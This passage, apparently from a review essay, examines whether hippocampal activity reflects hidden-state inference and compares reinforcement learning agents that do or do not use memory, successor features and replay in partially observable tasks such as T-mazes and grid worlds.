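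Distinct activity in identical places could also come from a fading trace of recent events, as in the temporal context model of memory, without any inference. The mouse study contains some evidence against this explanation. When the mice reached the last grey stretch, they had just drunk on far trials but had drunk much earlier on near trials. A trace of recent events should have made activity there differ between the two trial types, but it stayed similar in most mice.

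Further evidence comes from occasional trials after training in which Sun and colleagues lengthened the grey stretch after the indicator, so that the near zone began at 180 centimetres instead of 130. On near trials, neurons that normally fired just before the near zone kept firing through the extra stretch. On far trials, activity switched to the pattern that normally came before the far zone. When the near zone appeared, the activity returned to the pattern for that zone. The mice had seen the same grey walls and run the same distance on both kinds of trial, so neither explains the difference. The hippocampus seems to have represented the most plausible known state, then updated it when the near zone appeared. This test used only three mice.

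*Hippocampal remapping as hidden state inference* makes a similar argument about changes between environments. It proposes that place fields rearrange when the animal's belief about its context changes, which need not coincide with a visible change in the surroundings.

Three trained mice needed an average of 147 trials to learn each new pair of indicator designs, compared with 483 for the original pair. Hippocampal activity beyond the indicator closely matched the old pattern. The mice seem to have linked the new cues to states they already had. Any model that first identifies states could do this, including one that then computes successor predictions from them.

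Other splitter-cell experiments fit less well. *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal*, a review, describes rats that alternated between the arms of a T-maze. Without a delay between trials, 41 to 44 per cent of cells on the central stem were splitter cells. With a delay, the figure was only 4 to 15 per cent, although splitting did occur during the delay itself. A CSCG that solved the task would have to keep the two kinds of trial distinct all the way to the junction, so a trace that fades with time explains the loss more easily. But splitter cells are often more common when experimenters use barriers to guide the animals during training, which suggests that the animals' understanding of the task matters as well as the time since the last trial. According to the review, neither explanation accounts for all the data.

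The T-maze task without a delay did not require the hippocampus, even though splitter cells were plentiful on the stem, whereas the version with few splitter cells there did. Splitter cells can therefore be common when behaviour doesn't depend on them. Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, raises a similar objection to the mouse study. A mouse could probably learn which of two patterns predicts early water without an intact hippocampus, and a straight virtual track hardly resembles finding a way home across open country. The recordings may therefore show the hippocampus keeping track of a task that other areas solve.

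*Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in the ventral hippocampus* (2024) reports causal evidence that mice needed the ventral hippocampus to infer a hidden state when choosing between two options with uncertain rewards. Neurons there also distinguished the two hidden contexts. However, this hidden state was of a simpler kind than the one Sun and colleagues studied, and they imaged the dorsal hippocampus. To connect the two results, researchers could silence dorsal CA1 in trained mice between the indicator and the near reward zone. If dorsal CA1 activity carries the inferred state that guides behaviour, the mice should go back to licking in the near zone on far trials.

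## Do artificial agents need successor representations or replay when much is hidden?

Different hippocampal activity for places that look identical solves only part of the problem, because the animal still has to learn which action to take. Researchers can test whether an artificial agent needs a component by removing it, retraining the agent and seeing what it can no longer do. The strongest case against needing successor representations or replay comes from an agent that has neither and still learns a task in which rats must remember something they can no longer see.

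### A T-maze without either

Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, modelled an experiment in a plus-shaped maze. On each trial the experimenters blocked one arm, so a rat that started in the north or south arm had to choose between the two side arms. Two rules alternated in blocks of trials. Under the egocentric rule, the food was always to the rat's right. Under the allocentric rule, the food stayed in one place, so a rat had to turn right from the south arm and left from the north arm. The rats had to discover the current rule by trial and error. Eight rats performed above chance and about equally well under both rules.

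The agents moved through a 9-by-9 grid version of the maze by stepping forward or rotating. Cues near the start showed which arm an agent had come from. In the most restricted condition, an agent saw only a 3-by-3 patch of squares, none of them behind it, so the cues were out of sight at the junction. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of action values and learns from TD errors. The standard version trains on a large store of past transitions, but Pedamonti and colleagues kept only the latest transition, so there was no replay.

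The network had one layer named after CA3 and one after CA1. In the recurrent agent, the CA3 layer had 50 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which carry activity from one step to the next and learn what to keep and overwrite. In the feedforward agent, activity depended only on the current view.

With the 3-by-3 view, the recurrent agent learned both rules. The feedforward agent learned the egocentric rule but stayed around chance on the allocentric one. Widening its view to 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 did not help, and it learned both rules only when it could see the whole maze. A recurrent agent whose CA3 connections could not change also did not learn both rules, so the network has to learn what to remember.

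The starting arm is hidden at the junction under both rules, but it matters under only one. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, derive how much an agent must lose when it cannot tell states apart. With two actions, let δ be the advantage of the first action over the second in a given hidden state. The unavoidable loss is

½ (E|δ| − |E[δ]|),

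where both averages run over the states that fit what the agent has to go on. For the feedforward agent, that is the view of the junction. Let δ be the advantage of turning right, with food worth 1. Under the egocentric rule, δ is 1 from either start, so the loss is ½ × (1 − 1) = 0. Under the allocentric rule, δ is 1 from the south and −1 from the north, so the loss is ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5, and the agent finds the food half the time. Remembering the cue removes the loss. Successor features computed from the same view could not, and neither could any amount of replay.

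### How well the agents match rats

Pedamonti and colleagues also compared the agents with recordings of 612 CA1 neurons from five rats. They used a statistical method that divides population activity into parts related to the rule and starting arm, to time, and to whether the choice was correct. The recurrent agent matched the rats better than the feedforward agent did on the first two parts, and both matched them equally well on the third.

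The feedforward agent is a weak comparison because it never learned the allocentric rule, so there was little reason to expect it to represent that rule. It is more useful to compare recurrent agents trained with the restricted view and with the full view, because both learned the task. The restricted view again gave a better match to the neural activity related to the rule and to time. However, the recurrent agent that saw the whole maze was slightly closer to the rats in how long it spent at each position. The case that the rats were solving a memory problem therefore rests on the neural recordings and on tests in altered mazes.

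In those tests, the recurrent agent with the restricted view coped with stems of up to 32 steps after training on a stem of 4 steps. It also succeeded on more than 60 per cent of trials when nine in ten cues were missing, partly by defaulting to a right turn, which is correct in three of the four combinations of rule and starting arm. Agents trained with the full view failed completely when the researchers removed all the cues.

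The agents also had help that the rats did not. Each network had two sets of outputs, one for each rule, and the researchers switched to the correct set. With a single set, the agent could not learn all the tasks, even when the researchers added replay. Adding an input that identified the current rule also solved the problem. With either kind of help, the agent only had to remember which arm it had started from, while the rats also had to infer an unannounced rule from their successes and failures. Learning signals in the network never crossed from one trial to the next, so the network was not trained to remember the previous trial's outcome. Pedamonti and colleagues suggest adding hidden-state inference in future work.

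The experiment by Pedamonti and colleagues shows that memory and ordinary action values are enough for this maze once the rule is known. It doesn't show that rats lack a predictive map, because none of the agents had one for comparison. It also doesn't show that replay is useless, because replay usually reduces the number of real trials an agent needs, and these agents had 10,000. The researchers expect replay to be essential for stable learning in more complex tasks.

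### Successor features from a partial view

The maze did not test the main advantage of successor features, which is that an agent can adapt quickly when rewards change. An agent that knows its world only through images must learn the features as well as the predictions to have that advantage, and the usual TD rule can then fail badly. The rule trains the successor features ψ(s) to equal φ(s) + γψ(s′), where φ(s) are the features. With γ at 0.99, a network can reduce the error to zero by setting every feature to 0.01 and every successor feature to 1, because 0.01 + 0.99 × 1 = 1. The features then no longer distinguish one state from another.

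*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) avoids collapse to constant features by training the network on rewards, using two errors. The first adjusts the reward weights w so that φ·w predicts the next reward. The second is the ordinary TD error for values, with ψ·w as the action value, and it adjusts ψ and φ. Constant features no longer give zero error, because they would predict the same reward everywhere.

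A weakness of this solution is that it constrains only the value ψ·w, a single number, while ψ has 256 entries. If w were (1, 1), for example, successor features of (3, 1) and (1, 3) would both give a value of 4. Chua and colleagues argue mathematically that their rule follows the usual one in the direction of w, but other directions are largely unconstrained. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the network learns real successor predictions.

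The agents trained in 10-by-10 grids, where they saw either the whole grid or only the part in front of them. They had no memory and saw one image at a time, but they learned from a store of 100,000 past transitions. After training, the researchers compared the learned features with the exact successor matrix, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What changed between tasks | Partial view, before and after training | Whole grid, before and after training |
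|---|---|---|
| Goal and passage through the wall | 0.24 → 0.32 | 0.11 → 0.33 |
| Goal only | 0.26 → 0.34 | 0.11 → 0.33 |

None of the correlations is high, and the final ones are about the same for both views. Training added only 0.07 or 0.08 with a partial view, compared with 0.22 with the whole grid, because an untrained network with a partial view already scored about 0.25. The paper describes its method as having the highest correlation in the first environment under partial view, but it reports a higher one, 0.34, for a rival method that combines three kinds of error.

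The agents faced two tasks in turn, each twice. When the researchers deleted the stored transitions at every switch, the agent with successor features earned more reward than an ordinary deep Q-learning agent and adapted better to later tasks, including with a partial view. When they kept the transitions, the agents with a partial view did about equally well in the first environment, but the successor-feature agent relearned faster in the second. A further test in a three-dimensional building with four rooms also favoured successor features, but the researchers gave each room its own wall texture to make it easier to recognise.

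These tests show that an agent can learn useful successor features from partial views when the current view contains a good deal of information about its location. An agent like this would still fail at the junction of the T-maze. The deep Q-learning agent it beat had no memory either, so the comparison doesn't show how successor features would do against a recurrent agent.

### Features that need no replay

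A newer method removes most of the learning. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) builds on the proposal that grid cells correspond to eigenvectors of the transition table, and uses such eigenvectors as features. Each successor feature is then a fixed multiple of the feature itself, so the agent needs neither a network to learn successor features nor a store of transitions to train one. When the goal moves, the agent only has to fit new reward weights.

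The researchers used a 12-by-12 grid with 84 open squares and switched between two goals every 250,000 steps. Their agents' return dipped briefly at each switch but otherwise stayed near the maximum. Chua and colleagues' agent and a deep Q-learning agent both lost most of their return at each switch, although they had 100,000 stored transitions, which the researchers cleared each time.

The new agents are designed for full observation. One version receives a picture of the whole grid and uses a network trained beforehand on images of every square. The other receives the number of the square it is in. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the agents compared do not have equal information and that partial observability remains untested.

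The second version of the method builds its eigenvectors by recording which squares and actions follow one another. If two squares looked the same and the agent had only their appearance to go on, it would merge them into one, and its map would contain routes that do not exist. The agent would first have to tell such squares apart, as clone models do. The record of transitions also serves part of the purpose that replay serves in other agents, because it keeps past steps available for later calculation. This agent can use a stored model instead of replay because its world is small and every place has a label.

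The values also assume an agent that moves at random, so choosing the best action according to them is only one step of improvement over random movement. That is enough to reach a single goal, but not when there are both rewards and penalties. In the researchers' example, a mouse can reach some cheese only through a narrow corridor with lava on both sides. A randomly moving mouse would probably touch the lava, so an agent that follows these values avoids the corridor even though it could walk through safely.

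### Giving successor predictions a memory

Combining successor predictions with memory is the obvious next step, and researchers can test it in agents built for zero-shot reinforcement learning. Such an agent first learns without rewards, either by exploring or from existing data, and must then produce a good policy for a new reward without further training. Many of these agents predict a successor measure, which extends the successor representation to continuous environments by giving the expected discounted number of visits to any region instead of to single states.

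The forward-backward representation, as *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, splits this measure into two lists of numbers:

m(s, a, s′) = F(s, a) · B(s′).

F describes where an action leads, and B describes a place the agent might reach. To get the expected visits to s′, the agent multiplies m by how common s′ is in its data. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this approach as aligning the future of one state with the past of another, and reports that it has worked in a wider range of settings than successor features.

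Suppose the data contain two places equally often, one with food and one with water. Let B be (1, 0) for food and (0, 1) for water, and let F be (0.8, 0.1) for turning left and (0.2, 0.6) for turning right. The agent describes a task by a code z, the average of reward times B over the data. If food is worth 10 and water nothing, z is 0.5 × 10 × (1, 0) = (5, 0). The value of an action is F · z, so left is worth 4 and right is worth 1. If the reward moves to the water, z becomes (0, 5), so left is worth 0.5 and right is worth 3. In the full method, F also depends on z because the agent behaves differently in different tasks.

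Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, found that such an agent fails in two separate ways when its observations are unreliable. The agent misjudges where its actions lead if F receives a poor observation, and misjudges the task itself if B does. For example, if two rooms look the same but only one contains food, B gives both rooms the same code, and the agent will treat either room as a goal.

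To fix this, they give F, B and the policy each a GRU that summarises the last 32 observations and actions. The agent then predicts future stretches of experience instead of future states, and the summary only has to be good enough to support those predictions. Unlike Vértes and Sahani's agent, this one has no explicit belief and no separate model of how hidden states change.

The researchers tested three simulated bodies, Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, on several movement tasks each. In one condition they added noise to the readings, and in another each reading went blank with probability 0.2. In five of the six combinations of body and condition, the agent without memory scored less than half as much as one given the true state. Giving it the last four observations and actions raised its scores on Walker and Quadruped but lowered them on Cheetah. The GRU agent scored higher than this version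 on Cheetah and Quadruped and about the same on Walker. On Quadruped, it came close to the agent given the true state.

A second set of tests hid the body's mass and damping from the agents, which had trained on bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal values. At the normal values, the agent without memory matched the full-state agent on two of the three bodies. It did worse at twice the normal values, where memory helped most. On two bodies, the GRU agent scored slightly above the agent meant to mark the upper limit. Jeen and colleagues suspect that the data for that limit were poorer, so the comparison among the other agents is more trustworthy than their distance from the limit.

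The kind of memory also mattered. Transformers and a structured state-space model, both newer sequence models, did worse than the GRU. Training collapsed when both F and B used one of them. Adding memory to a successor measure is therefore not yet routine, and many zero-shot agents still don't use memory. For instance, *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) defines both its features and its successor features over full states.

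In principle, an agent with this kind of memory could also learn the value of gathering information, which Vértes and Sahani's agent could not do because its value was linear in its belief. Here F can be any function of the agent's history, so listening at the two doors could have a higher value than standing still. The tests did not check this, because noise and blank readings were equally common whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to gain by going somewhere to look.

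### Why a recurrent agent has to replay sequences

An agent that sees the state can learn from a stored transition on its own, but an agent that relies on memory also needs information from earlier steps. In the T-maze with a light at the foot of the stem, suppose a recurrent agent replays only the steps at the junction, with its memory blank. It can't tell which way the light pointed on each trial, so it values both turns at 0.5, as a feedforward agent would.

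The agent therefore has to replay a sequence that starts early enough to include the light. Real episodes can be long, so programs usually store or sample shorter stretches, and each stretch then needs a memory state to start from.

The easiest option is to set the memory to zero at the start of each stretch, as Jeen and colleagues do. This works if the missing information is recent. If each reading independently has a one in five chance of being blank, the chance that the last four are all blank is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, so a stretch of 32 steps almost always contains what the agent needs. The method fails if the stem of the maze takes 40 steps to cross, because no stretch of 32 steps can contain both the light and the turn.

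A program can instead save the memory state along with each stretch, but the network keeps changing. Suppose a unit was active after the left light when the agent stored the episode, but has since come to signal the right light. Replaying the old state would then teach the agent to turn left when that unit signals the right light. Replay from the saved state also leaves out the moment when the agent saw the light, so the error at the junction cannot teach the network to remember the light.

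The third option is a warm-up, in which the current network first runs through the steps before the stretch without learning from them. This rebuilds a memory state in the form the current network uses. For the 40-step stem, the network could have to process 72 steps to learn from 32. If the warm-up starts after the light, the memory state will still lack the information the light provided.

Whichever method the program uses, training on sequences makes each batch less varied. A batch of 256 separate transitions can come from 256 different moments, while 256 steps in sequences of 32 come from only eight stretches of experience. Deep reinforcement learning uses replay partly to mix experiences, so a recurrent agent loses some of this benefit.

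Pedamonti and colleagues' agent avoids this problem by learning during each trial. Its memory state is always current, and errors can propagate back through up to 128 steps of the trial, but it uses each experience only once. Jeen and colleagues' agents instead learn entirely from a fixed set of recorded sequences. Their experiments varied the agents' memory but always used this kind of training, so they cannot show how much replay contributed.

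Replay has a more specific job in a model for robot navigation. Dukenbaev, Gerstenslager and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation*, simulate place cells that respond to the distances and directions of walls. When the robot first reaches its goal, the model replays the place cells from its path in reverse and strengthens their connections to a reward cell. A cell replayed t steps after the goal receives a share of

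e^(−t/τ),

where τ sets how quickly the effect fades. If τ is 10, a place ten steps from the goal receives 37 per cent as much as the goal itself. A single success can thus give the whole path a graded value. The model's online rule compares the predicted reward only with the reward received, and leaves out the value of the next place, so the model relies on replay to carry value over long distances.

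This shows how replay can speed up learning, but the improvements that Dukenbaev and colleagues report come from comparing several sizes of place field with one size, so they are evidence for using several sizes rather than for replay. The place cells also depend on the robot's current surroundings, so two identical rooms that faced the same way would activate the same cells, and replaying the path through one would also give value to the other.

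### What each ingredient has been shown to buy

Memory has the broadest support, because researchers have compared otherwise similar agents with and without it in very different tasks. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a robot's average success rate rose from 46.7 per cent with no stored history to 62.9 per cent with a memory of length six. On repetition tasks, a memory of length two was slightly worse than none (44.2 against 46.4 per cent), but length six raised success to 61.6 per cent. *PACE-WM* (2026) adds a recurrent memory to an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. On a reaching task, the agent succeeded 98 per cent of the time with a memory of its past actions and 84 per cent without any history.

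The most useful kind of memory differed between the two studies. The robots did much better when they stored what they had seen than when they stored the positions of their own joints. On the reaching task, a history of images raised success only to 86 per cent, far less than a history of actions did. Memory helps when it supplies information missing from the present view, and that information differs between tasks.

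| Ingredient | Test | Result | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | T-maze with a 3-by-3 view | learns both rules, where a feedforward agent learns one | the agent was told which rule applied |
| Memory | successor measure with noisy or blank readings | improves on the version without memory, nearly to full-state level on one body | no task required a search for information |
| Predictive features | grids with a partial view and changing tasks | adapts to new tasks better than deep Q-learning in some conditions | neither agent had a memory |
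| Predictive features | grid with a moving goal, fully observed | keeps nearly the maximum return | whether it works when places look alike |
| Replay | T-maze with one set of outputs for both rules | still fails to learn all the tasks | whether replay would save trials when the rule is known |

So far, predictive features have helped mainly when the reward changes. Jeen and colleagues' agents can take on a new task using at most about 10,000 labelled examples and no further training, which an agent that stores values for one task cannot do. The case for predictive features is weaker when the task is fixed. Jeen and colleagues cite work by Ni and colleagues in which a carefully built but ordinary recurrent agent could outperform methods designed for particular kinds of hidden information.

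The evidence on replay is the thinnest, because these experiments used it in either none or all of the agents they compared. To separate the three ingredients, researchers could train recurrent agents on a T-maze with a long stem, with or without successor features and with or without sequence replay, and count the real trials each agent needs. After the agents had learned the maze, the researchers would move the food. If successor features help mainly with changed rewards, they should make little difference before the move and a large one after it. If replay mainly saves experience, agents without it should reach the same performance but need many more trials.
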